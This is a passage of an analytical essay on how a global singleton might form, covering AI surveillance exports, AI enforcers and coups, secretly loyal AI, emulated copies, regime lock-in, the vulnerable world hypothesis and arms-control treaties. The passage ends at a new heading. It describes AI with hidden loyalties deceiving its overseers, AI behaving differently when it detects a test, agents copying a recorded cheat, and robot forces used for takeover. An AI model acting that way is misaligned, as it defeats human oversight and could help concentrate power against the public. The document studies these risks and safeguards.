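If surveillance makes regimes more secure, it does so for every government that buys it. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 deals in which Chinese facial-recognition companies sold AI abroad, and one of their sources covers purchases by governments in 75 countries. Dozens of governments could become harder to overthrow and harder for a foreign power to subvert. Power would then be more concentrated within each state, as it was when kings bought cannon, but no less divided among states.

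Export controls on chips would do little to stop this surveillance. A chip that performs 350 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for a good AI chip, could run one person's 30,000 daily tokens of speech through a model with three billion parameters in about half a second. One chip could therefore process the speech of about 170,000 people, and a country of 50 million would need only about 300 chips.

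A supplier of surveillance systems could gain an advantage over its customers by keeping secret access to the systems it sold. It might be able to learn which generals were unhappy or disable a government's cameras during a coup. A customer that feared this could buy from another supplier or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Small countries with few choices would be the most exposed, but a would-be singleton has to control the great powers, which can build their own systems.

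Surveillance would help a leader much more after it had defeated its rivals. A common rule of thumb is that an occupying power needs about 20 soldiers or police for every thousand inhabitants. To occupy the rest of the world, the United States would need about 153 million, nearly as many people as its workforce. If surveillance let each officer do the work of ten, it would need about 15 million. That might be possible with local recruits, although nobody has shown that surveillance would bring close to a tenfold gain. The Chinese police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers, but they were policing their own country in peacetime.

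Bostrom's tags would work as intended only if every country adopted them, since a plotter could move to any country that refused. Unless governments agreed to worldwide surveillance, someone would need authority over all states before it could begin, so a singleton would have to form before it could build such a system.

Caplan thought the risk of lasting totalitarianism depended heavily on the number of states. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He would lower this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 percent if the number fell to one. These guesses imply at most a 20 percent chance that the number falls to one and stays there, since a quarter of that chance can't exceed the 5 percent total. Caplan expected any world government to begin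 democratically. He considered it highly implausible that the inventor of a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could keep it from others long enough to take over the world.

Encryption protects opponents at the collection step. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so a government that intercepts it learns at most who wrote to whom and when. A list of contacts can still reveal how a conspiracy is organized, and a government can break into a phone if it finds a flaw before the phone's maker fixes it. Encryption also helps rival governments keep their plans from a leader with better spies.

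Encryption does not protect a message from a camera that can see the screen. Bostrom's tag would film the wearer's hands and nearby objects, so it could record a message as the wearer typed it. The wearer could prevent this only by removing or covering the tag. The system would detect that within moments, but someone would still have to go and find the wearer.

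## AI enforcers that need no human cooperation

An AI enforcer is an AI system or robot that does the work of soldiers, police or officials and obeys whoever commands it. Every ruler so far has depended on people who could refuse orders. For example, when someone covers a surveillance tag, a police officer has to go and find them, and the officer may decide not to. An AI enforcer would end rulers' dependence on such people if it worked as its owner hoped.

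### Why rulers have needed people

In March 1920, troops who opposed Germany's young republic marched into Berlin and installed the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled, but senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the city's trains, power and water. Kapp gave up within five days without losing a battle.

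In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues tried to explain how many people a ruler has to please. They define the selectorate as everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the part of that group whose support the leader needs. A ruler with $10 billion to spend and a coalition of 1,000 can give each member $10 million. If the coalition is 10 million voters, each would get only $1,000, so the ruler does better to spend the money on things everyone can use, such as roads.

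Supporters are most loyal when the coalition is a small part of the selectorate. If a challenger will pick 1,000 supporters from 100,000 candidates, someone who helps the challenger win may have only about a 1 percent chance of a place in the new coalition. AI enforcers that always obeyed would shrink the coalition further, perhaps to the few people able to reprogram them or switch them off. On this theory, the ruler would then have little reason to spend money on anyone else.

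Soldiers can usually remove a ruler faster than anyone else can. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. According to *When the world's at stake*, a review of the book in War on the Rocks, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, rejecting the common views that it is a kind of battle or violent election. Each officer wants to be on the winning side and has to guess what the others will do. Choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, and it is hard to tell who is winning during a coup. Plotters therefore try to convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them. Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact".

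Mass protest can also make soldiers and officials doubt that a ruler will survive. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) popularized political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded twice as often as armed ones, and that none had failed once 3.5 percent of the population took part. In the Philippines in 1986, millions of people protested in Manila, and the Marcos regime fell on the fourth day.

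Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the rule a tendency rather than a law. A movement that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak, and most successful movements never reached 3.5 percent. In a passage quoted by Commons Library, Chenoweth also points out that a movement usually has much broader support than the number of people in the streets suggests. Some of those supporters may work for the government.

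Bahrain is the most relevant of these cases to AI enforcers. Its royal family is Sunni and most of its citizens are Shia, and the government had recruited many of its police and soldiers from Sunni communities abroad. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent forces in March 2011. Few of these men had relatives or neighbors in the crowd, and robots would have none. One case can't prove that the lack of personal ties decided the outcome, but it fits the idea that protest works partly by winning over police and soldiers.

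### Loyal, secretly loyal and exclusive AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power. It describes three things that would make a coup more likely, even in an established democracy.

AI enforcers could be openly loyal to a single leader. A president who is also commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to want military robots to follow presidential orders. If developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first, the robots may carry out an illegal order. During a war or a crisis, a government might deploy them before anyone had settled that question.

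An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and his coauthors think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to benefit. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about the models' aims, but in 2025 such deception was basic, easy to discover and laborious to produce. If AI systems took over most AI development, fewer people would be able to notice a hidden loyalty, and one generation of models could pass it on to the next.

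The remaining risk is that a few people gain exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else has. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and an executive might demand a version without safeguards or monitoring. The paper also predicted that the number of leading AI projects would shrink. In late 2026, rivals still commonly matched a leading model on general tests within months, which makes one company's exclusive access less likely to last. Rivals catching up does less to stop a few people inside a company from having better AI than their colleagues or government.

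Automating part of an army could be enough for a leader to seize power. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening. Suppose a leader needs five of an army's ten battalions, and each human commander has an independent 30 percent chance of joining. The leader's chances rise quickly as robot battalions that always obey replace human ones.

| Robot battalions | Human battalions still needed | Chance of success |
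|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 10 | 15% |
| 1 | 4 of 9 | 27% |
| 2 | 3 of 8 | 45% |
| 3 | 2 of 7 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 of 6 | 88% |
| 5 | None | 100% |

Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions would not be independent. According to Singh, seeing three robot battalions in the capital would probably persuade some human battalions to join, so the true chance could be higher than 67 percent.

Davidson and his coauthors also describe coups that start without any robots in the army. An executive whose AI had automated research and manufacturing might build a private force before anyone noticed. A head of state might replace officials with loyal AI and use it to enforce neglected laws only against opponents. In either case, AI workers could keep the trains, power stations and central bank running through a strike like the one that defeated the Kapp Putsch. A government that earned most of its revenue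 by taxing AI companies would also depend less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do today.

### Copies that never change their minds

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) explained how a state might obtain enforcers it could trust. An emulation is software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do that person's work. A state could save a loyal emulation, test copies of it in staged situations and inspect the software directly. It could then run billions of copies as its army, bureaucracy and police, with perhaps one copy for every other resident. After a short period of work, it would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved version, so that experience would not change the copies' opinions.

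Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, and he expects competition to favor such groups. An emulation that doesn't mind deletion can do a short job while it is freshest and then be replaced by another copy, which Shulman thinks could make quick tasks several times as productive. A country that allowed superorganisms might outgrow those that banned them.

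Nobody has emulated a human brain, but today's language models already have a feature that Shulman's plan relies on. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so an operator can start every task with an identical copy. If each new copy needs two hours to read up on its duties, the reading takes up about 8 percent of its time when copies are replaced daily and about 1 percent when they are replaced weekly. But an AI police officer replaced every day knows nothing about its neighborhood except what earlier copies wrote down, and those notes can change how the new copy behaves. Some agents in Vaid's experiments started cheating after seeing a cheat in their team's records, though nobody had retrained them.

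Hanson doubted that loyalty could hold such large groups together. He observed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that firms and teams share values much more closely than nations do, and inferred that shared values are hard to maintain at large scale. Copies that learn different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind, while a single copy that is fairly good at everything may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Property rights and contracts already give people with different values an easier way to cooperate. Hanson concluded that emulations might support somewhat larger organizations than people do, which would still be far smaller than one that spans the world.

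This objection is stronger for an economy than for a police force. A ruler may gladly accept unimaginative police if they are loyal, as long as no rival has police who are both loyal and inventive. The ruler could also leave the economy to ordinary trade and use copies only for enforcement.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, argues that advanced AI could preserve a regime's goals for millions of years or more. The regime would store a precise record of its goals in many places, correct errors by comparing the copies, and have AI institutions pursue the goals. Suppose it keeps five copies and repairs them every year, and each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted each year. A majority would be corrupted in the same year only about once in 100,000 years.

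The AI that interprets the record could still drift as it learns. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests reloading the original version from time to time to check its successors, as if Americans could consult Madison and Hamilton about the Constitution. Caplan thought the Soviet Union was undone by new leaders who no longer believed in the system, and a regime of this kind would not face that problem. The original version might still misjudge situations its makers never imagined, and by then nobody might have the power to overrule it. Rival states could also preserve themselves this way, which would prolong a divided world.

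### What people still do in 2026

Armies have automated killing far more than the work that supports it. People still fly most of Ukraine's attack drones, and people build, arm, repair and reprogram them. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Kharkiv with only ground robots and drones. Soldiers controlled the machines from a safe distance, but the attack still depended on their willingness to take part.

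Remote control may already weaken the check that soldiers provide, since one operator can do the work of several riflemen without facing the people being attacked. Rules on autonomous weapons don't fully protect that check. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve every shot.

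Police mostly use machines to watch people and sort information. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot, but officers made the decision and steered the robot. The Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition still needed officers to make arrests.

Paperwork is easier to automate because it needs no robot body. A tax office or a licensing board might run largely on AI years before an army could. A ruler could then replace reluctant clerks like those who obstructed Kapp, but would still depend on soldiers. AI can't yet do even this office work reliably, since OpenAI's agents still failed at many of the tasks its researchers gave them in 2026.

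### How enforcers could fail their ruler

An army of robots running copies of the same AI would tend to obey or refuse an order as one. If 5 percent of human soldiers refuse an order, the commander still has the other 95 percent. If the robots have a 5 percent chance of recognizing the order as illegal, and all receive it in the same form, there is a roughly 5 percent chance that the whole army will refuse. If different units ran different models, refusals would look more like those of a human army.

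A ruler with a private copy of the robots' AI might be able to find out in advance whether the robots would obey an order. The ruler could give the copy that order a thousand times in simulation without needing to tell anyone else, whereas human plotters risk exposure every time they sound out an officer. The results could mislead the ruler, however, if the AI recognized the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

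A robot army could also be subverted. If AI from one company designs most military systems, as Forethought considers possible, a flaw in one robot may exist in nearly all of them. A hacker who found it could disable part of the army and take over the rest. The ruler would have to worry about foreign governments, criminals and the engineers who send out software updates. In selectorate theory's terms, a ruler who replaced a million soldiers with robots would depend on perhaps a few dozen engineers, each of whom would be extremely valuable to a challenger.

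People who maintain the robots would keep some power too, although they would have to hold out much longer than soldiers who refuse to fire. If each robot broke down once every two months on average and nobody repaired it, about 61 percent would still work after one month, 22 percent after three and 5 percent after six. Meanwhile, the ruler could use the working robots to threaten the mechanics. Foreign suppliers would be harder to threaten. A ruler cut off from Taiwan's chip plants or the Dutch machines they use would struggle to replace lost robots, unless stockpiles lasted until domestic factories were ready. This leverage disappears only when AI can do the repairs, run the mines and factories, and build the machines that make the chips.

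### Building in refusal

The properties that make AI enforcers dangerous could also make them a safeguard. In the example with ten battalions, three robot battalions that always obey the leader raise the chance of a coup from 15 to 67 percent. If those three instead always refuse unlawful orders, the leader needs five of the seven human battalions, and the chance falls to 3 percent.

Some developers have begun to write such refusals into their rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company noted that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. A military might also train its own models.

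It is hard to specify which orders an AI should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the legislature and the courts may each claim that the law is on their side. Davidson and his coauthors point out that an AI trained to defer completely to a court would let the court stage a coup. Soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed all the powers of government. If the AI interprets the law alone, someone may find a loophole that no reasonable person would accept. Davidson and his coauthors recommend testing the rules against an enormous number of odd cases before deployment. They also suggest forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could act against a domestic rebellion.

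Other safeguards would divide control. Each of many officers could command a small group of robots, or any large operation could require approval from several people. A government could also buy from several suppliers and require an off-switch that works even if the AI resists. Suppose each supplier's robots independently have a 10 percent chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotter. With a single supplier, the plotter has a 10 percent chance of controlling the whole force. If three suppliers each provide a third of the robots, the chance of controlling at least two-thirds of the force is under 3 percent. But if all three used the same AI model to design their robots, the chance could return to 10 percent.

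These measures work best if they are in place before anyone tries to seize power. Davidson and his coauthors argue that even ambitious politicians and executives have reason to support them now, because none can be sure of ending up in control. A dictator already in control would have much less reason to agree.

### From one state to the world

Every government that could afford AI enforcers might buy them. They could strengthen many presidents and generals at once, just as cannon strengthened many European kings at home without bringing the continent under a single ruler. A coup in a small country would leave the great powers as they were. Forethought's report expresses more concern about a coup in the country that leads in AI, because its new ruler might dominate other countries if AI progress had given that country a huge advantage.

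If a foreign government's soldiers and police were machines secretly built to obey their maker, the maker could take over the state by giving an order, without an invasion. Small and poor countries are more likely to fall under someone's control this way than great powers, which would have strong reasons to build their own enforcers, as they would with surveillance systems.

Shulman suggests that a state of loyal copies would also be harder to deter. Suppose it could destroy a rival by striking first, but retaliation would destroy 90 percent of its population. Ordinary citizens would see this as a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism might accept the loss, since it could replace the lost members once it had built new computers. This would weaken the protection that nuclear weapons give a rival. But the retaliation could destroy the power stations and chip plants needed to replace them,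 and a human ruler would still expect to die.

AI enforcers would help a conqueror most after the war, by reducing the number of human troops needed for an occupation. *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (Dupuy Institute, 2016) attributes the rule of thumb of 20 troops per thousand inhabitants to the RAND analyst James Quinlivan, who looked at 13 historical cases. For Iraq's 25 million people in 2003, the rule called for 500,000 foreign troops. The United States kept roughly 150,000 there, about six per thousand, and soon faced an insurgency.

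*Boots on the Ground* (McGrath 2006), a study for the US Army, found the rule too demanding. The successful operations it examined had an average of 10.8 troops per thousand people at their peak, ranging from about 4.9 in Japan after the Second World War to 21.1 in Kosovo in 1999. Troops in these operations had very different jobs, and the counts leave out local forces, which Quinlivan included for Malaya in the early 1950s. He reached 20 per thousand there only by adding 71,000 local police and home guards to 40,000 troops under British command, though McGrath thinks there were closer to 30,000 troops.

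Local cooperation helps explain why the ratio was so low in Japan, where the emperor had announced the surrender and the Japanese government and police kept working. Empires have managed with even lower ratios. In the 1880s Britain held India, a country of some 250 million people, with about 65,000 British soldiers and twice as many Indian ones, less than one soldier per thousand people. Britain depended on Indians who were willing to serve. When many Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857, it nearly lost control of northern India, and afterward it raised the share of British troops in the army.

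With robots, a conqueror might not need to recruit from the conquered population. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to buy and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. The table shows what occupying the rest of the world might cost the United States, assuming that one robot working around the clock does the work of 4.2 soldiers working 40 hours a week.

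| Troops per thousand people | Human troops | Robots | Yearly cost at $18 an hour | Yearly cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Quinlivan's rule) | 153 million | 36 million | $5.7 trillion | $320 billion |
| 10.8 (McGrath's average) | 82 million | 20 million | $3.1 trillion | $170 billion |
| 4.9 (Japan) | 37 million | 9 million | $1.4 trillion | $78 billion |

Under Quinlivan's rule, human recruits paid $30,000 a year would cost $4.6 trillion, and robots at $18 an hour would cost more. At $1 an hour, the whole robot occupation would cost about 1 percent of American output. No robot in 2026 can do a soldier's or police officer's whole job at either price. Soldiers on occupation duty also usually work more than 40 hours a week, so each robot would replace fewer of them than assumed in the table.

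The conqueror would also have to replace robots lost to resistance. If rebels with cheap drones destroyed 1 percent of 36 million robots every week, it would have to build about 19 million replacements a year, equal to roughly a fifth of the world's annual motor vehicle production. A leader with automated factories might manage that. The rebels would lose machines too, but they would need far fewer, and unlike the conqueror they could choose where to fight.

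## Singletons formed by agreement

States that joined a singleton voluntarily would not have to be conquered, and most would need little occupation. Technology could push states toward agreement by making it too dangerous to stay divided. It could also help them verify and enforce promises they can't rely on today.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that a divided world could become too dangerous. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

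The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which is about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent for over a decade.

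| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use devastating weapons | A nuclear first strike that reliably disarms the enemy |
| 2b | Many people each do a little harm for their own benefit | Global warming several times as severe as the real one |
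| 0 | A technology that seems safe causes a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 1 depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilization might last only a few years.

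Bostrom's remedy for Type 1 is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone, such as the worldwide surveillance tags described earlier. For Type 2a, it is global governance, meaning a reliable way to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to. Global governance is also the main remedy for Type 2b, because some states would otherwise leave the costly work to others. Neither remedy would help much with Type 0, since even people who cooperated perfectly would go ahead with a technology they wrongly believed to be safe.

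If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to police its population well, since a single state that refused would endanger the rest. If each of 193 states had an independent 99 percent chance of policing well enough, the chance that all of them would do so would be only 14 percent, so someone would have to compel any that did not.

Policing without global governance could make war more likely. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments skilled at collecting taxes, drafting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that it would worsen Type 2a dangers if states still had no reliable way to settle disputes.

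The global governance Bostrom describes would come close to a singleton, because it would have to overrule any state when civilization was at stake. But it would not need to collect taxes or draw borders, powers that his 2005 definition requires. Bostrom says that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would, in theory, do just as well, so his argument does not favor agreement over conquest.

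### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post, that nobody had shown him data in which small groups were becoming able to do more harm. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend of this kind. By Sandberg's measure, nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

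These findings are good evidence against a steady rise in danger but little evidence against a sudden one. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from 1920s data on explosives. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, said the bomb would never go off.

Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. It is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that more government might prevent against those it might cause. Bostrom says little about the second kind in his paper, though he acknowledges that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get to try anything else.

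Nielsen doubts that anyone can test Bostrom's hypothesis, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. The danger of each technology also depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, does much less damage in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire department. Nielsen describes an opposite view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that any technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or governance. He takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but is very reluctant to accept worldwide surveillance, and suspects there are other solutions. He asks whether a surveillance system could detect catastrophic plots while protecting people's liberties at least as well as they are today.

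States may fail to cooperate even against an obvious danger. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and Bostrom estimates that eliminating most of their weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion. Yet after decades of effort they achieved only limited disarmament. A new danger might leave far less time to negotiate. If a scientific paper accidentally showed how to make a devastating weapon, governments might have only days or hours to respond.

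### Weapons and the size of political units

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that as weapons become more destructive, political restraints must cover a larger area. Just as artillery made castles inadequate protection, missiles and nuclear weapons have left even the largest states unable to protect their people from attack by other states. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he concludes that security requires some form of world government based on mutual restraint.

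Nuclear weapons also block conquest, the usual way of creating a larger state. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, observes that states can now destroy one another more easily but have a much harder time conquering one another. People on Earth also have no outside enemy to unite against. Deudney therefore proposes that states restrain each other through arms control, without building a world state. For example, a global agency could hold part of every country's nuclear launch codes and release it only under agreed conditions.

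Such an agency could prevent a nuclear launch, but not an invasion by ordinary troops, so it would fall well short of a singleton. Deudney once expected that a nuclear attack would shock states into major reforms. By 2016 he was less confident, and thought an attack might instead lead to more arms racing and nuclear attacks.

Wendt (2003), also a political scientist, goes further in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*. He predicts a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence and guesses that it will emerge within 100 years. He accepts Deudney's point about weapons and adds that states make the problem worse by competing to invent better ones. But he doesn't think fear of war is enough to create a world state, because deterrence makes a divided world tolerable and no state wants to be the first to give up its weapons.

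Wendt thinks the missing force is a desire for recognition. People and nations want others to treat them as independent equals with rights, and they resist any order that denies them this. He expects the world to pass through five stages:

1. States treat each other as enemies with no right to exist.
2. They accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle their disputes peacefully.
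4. They defend each other against any aggressor.
5. They give a common authority the right to enforce peace.

The resulting world state could leave culture, economic policy and even armies under national control, as long as it could make binding decisions about the use of force. Wendt thinks a more complete European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify.

Wendt calls the move from the fourth stage to the fifth the most difficult step in the argument, because great powers already enjoy most of the benefits of recognition without submitting to anyone. He answers that destructive weapons will spread to smaller states and groups until great powers would rather accept equality under a common law than live with the threat. But great powers might instead respond with better defenses or stricter control of the weapons. The theory is also hard to refute because it allows for any number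 of setbacks.

In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig agrees that only a world state could reliably end the danger of nuclear war, but argues that great powers will not join one that a rival dominates. He thinks Deudney's milder arrangement has the same problem. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so an agency that enforced disarmament would need a great deal of power. In Craig's view, only the United States could lead such an effort, so Russia and China would refuse to take part.

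### Checking whether others keep their word

A state that disarms needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests largely because the superpowers could not agree on inspections. By 1972 each could use satellites to count the other's missile silos, which helped them agree to limit missile launchers. The treaty against biological weapons, opened for signature the same year, provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its program.

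Suppose a secret weapons program takes four years and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of discovering it each year. The program then has a 24 percent chance of staying hidden until it succeeds. If the annual chance of discovery rises to 60 percent, the chance of staying hidden falls to under 3 percent. Few governments would risk severe punishment at those odds. But if the weapon would let its owner dominate everyone else, other states might consider even 3 percent too high. They also need to discover the program early enough to stop it.

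Large AI data centers are fairly easy to find because they use so much electricity. It is much harder to know what the chips inside are doing, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. As software becomes more efficient, a forbidden project will need fewer chips and become easier to hide.

Inspectors can learn secrets unrelated to the treaty, which gives states a reason to keep them out. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must approve its use and officials see only the information they need. A treaty could apply the same idea between states. For example, an AI might examine a data center's records and report only whether they show a violation.

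### Making promises binding

The parties to a treaty could also build an AI to carry it out. They would agree on its instructions, inspect its training together and run it on computers that no single party controlled. An AI that only monitored compliance would leave enforcement to the parties. An AI that also commanded enough force to stop any party from breaking the treaty could become a singleton. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such an AI could last for an extremely long time if most of the world's economic and military powers created it and let it defend itself.

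Each party would worry that another had given the AI a hidden loyalty. If five states checked the AI independently, and each had a 60 percent chance of finding such a loyalty, the chance that all five would miss it would be only about 1 percent. If they all relied on the same test, that chance could be as high as 40 percent. As of 2026, nobody can examine a model well enough to guarantee that it has no hidden aims, and a treaty that let the AI resist changes would make any mistake very hard to correct.

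The self-enforcing code in Bostrom's 2005 note could bind states without a central enforcer, because its followers would treat each other better than they treated outsiders. Suppose following the code costs a country 2 percent of its income, while the trade advantages are worth 10 percent if the whole world takes part and proportionally less if only some of it does. Joining then pays once members make up more than 20 percent of the world economy. After that, each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest.

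This works only if members can recognize cheaters. If a country could get half the advantages of membership by pretending to follow the code, pretending would benefit it more than honest membership until members made up 40 percent of the world economy. If it could get 90 percent of the advantages, pretending would always benefit it more. Verification technology can therefore determine whether such a code spreads.

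The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used a mild form of this method. It restricted members' trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But substitutes for the chemicals were available, and the treaty did not require anyone to disarm. A great power with a large domestic economy might value its weapons more than the trade advantages of joining an agreement that did.

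### The Baruch Plan of 1946

*The failed plan to centralize the nukes* (2026) describes the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a plan to put atomic weapons under international control. American officials and scientists completed the report in March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. They concluded that ordinary inspections would not be enough, and proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control all the world's uranium and thorium, starting at the mine. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place.

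According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it stricter. Under his version, the United States would hand over nothing until a full system of inspection was working. The Security Council would punish any country caught with a secret atomic project, and no country could veto the punishment. On June 14, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

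The Soviets wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. They abstained when the plan came to a vote at the end of the year, and the talks were still deadlocked when the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

Each side had reasons to distrust the plan. American leaders feared that they would give up their bombs and then discover that the Soviets had secretly built some. Craig reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a 99 percent guarantee against cheating inadequate. Stalin would have had to open his country to foreign inspectors and stop his own atomic project while the Americans kept their weapons. He also saw that only the United States could supply the inspectors and the troops to punish violators, so an international authority would in practice be an American one.

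Better verification would have removed much of the American fear of cheating. It might also have made the timing easier to settle, because each side could have made concessions in stages and confirmed that the other had done the same. But it would have made the plan even less attractive to Stalin, who was already building a bomb. Reliable detection would have exposed his project to punishment he could not veto, and it would not have changed who ran the authority.

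The episode is a poor test of whether a sincere offer would have worked. Craig argues that Truman had largely given up on international control by then and wanted the Soviets to take the blame for its failure. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes more generally that radical plans to control a dangerous technology can win broad support that turns out to be weak or cynical.

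### AI commitments and narrow treaty bodies

The AI commitments of late 2026 are much weaker than the Baruch Plan. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, is voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Under it, six American companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The accord might make those companies more careful, but it places no limits on any government.

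Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). This is a request for negotiations, and states have not agreed on what the overseers could do.

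The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has much more power than any of these. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites around the world to check that countries are not diverting material into weapons.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | How it checks | Power over a great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies | Outside auditors | None |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Testing "where appropriate" | None |
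| Guterres's framework | All countries, if they agree | Independent oversight | Undecided |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Countries that accept inspections | International inspectors | None |
| Baruch Plan | All countries, if they had agreed | Inspection and control of uranium | Security Council action without a veto |

Even the International Atomic Energy Agency is far from a singleton. It reports violations to the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a response. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires most countries to accept the agency's inspections, lets those five keep their nuclear weapons and lets any member leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

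A treaty body is not a singleton if its strongest member can defy it or leave, or if it controls one weapon while its members can still threaten it with others. For example, the Baruch Plan's authority would have controlled uranium, but the Soviet army could still have overrun Western Europe.

An international body with authority over only one technology could become a singleton if that technology let it win every other kind of conflict. Suppose states agreed to let one international project build the most advanced AI and banned all others. If that AI could out-invent and outfight every national army, whoever ran the project could also dictate taxes and borders, even if the treaty mentioned only AI. The founding states could protect themselves by keeping the ability to shut the project down, but any state that could do this alone could also use that ability to escape the treaty.

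## Space settlement as a prize and as an escape

A government that ruled all of Earth would still not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition if independent space colonies were within its reach. Settling space could help a singleton form, because whoever first claims the resources beyond Earth might become far richer than everyone else. It could also prevent one, because settlers might go too far away for anyone to rule them.

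### Dividing the Sun's energy

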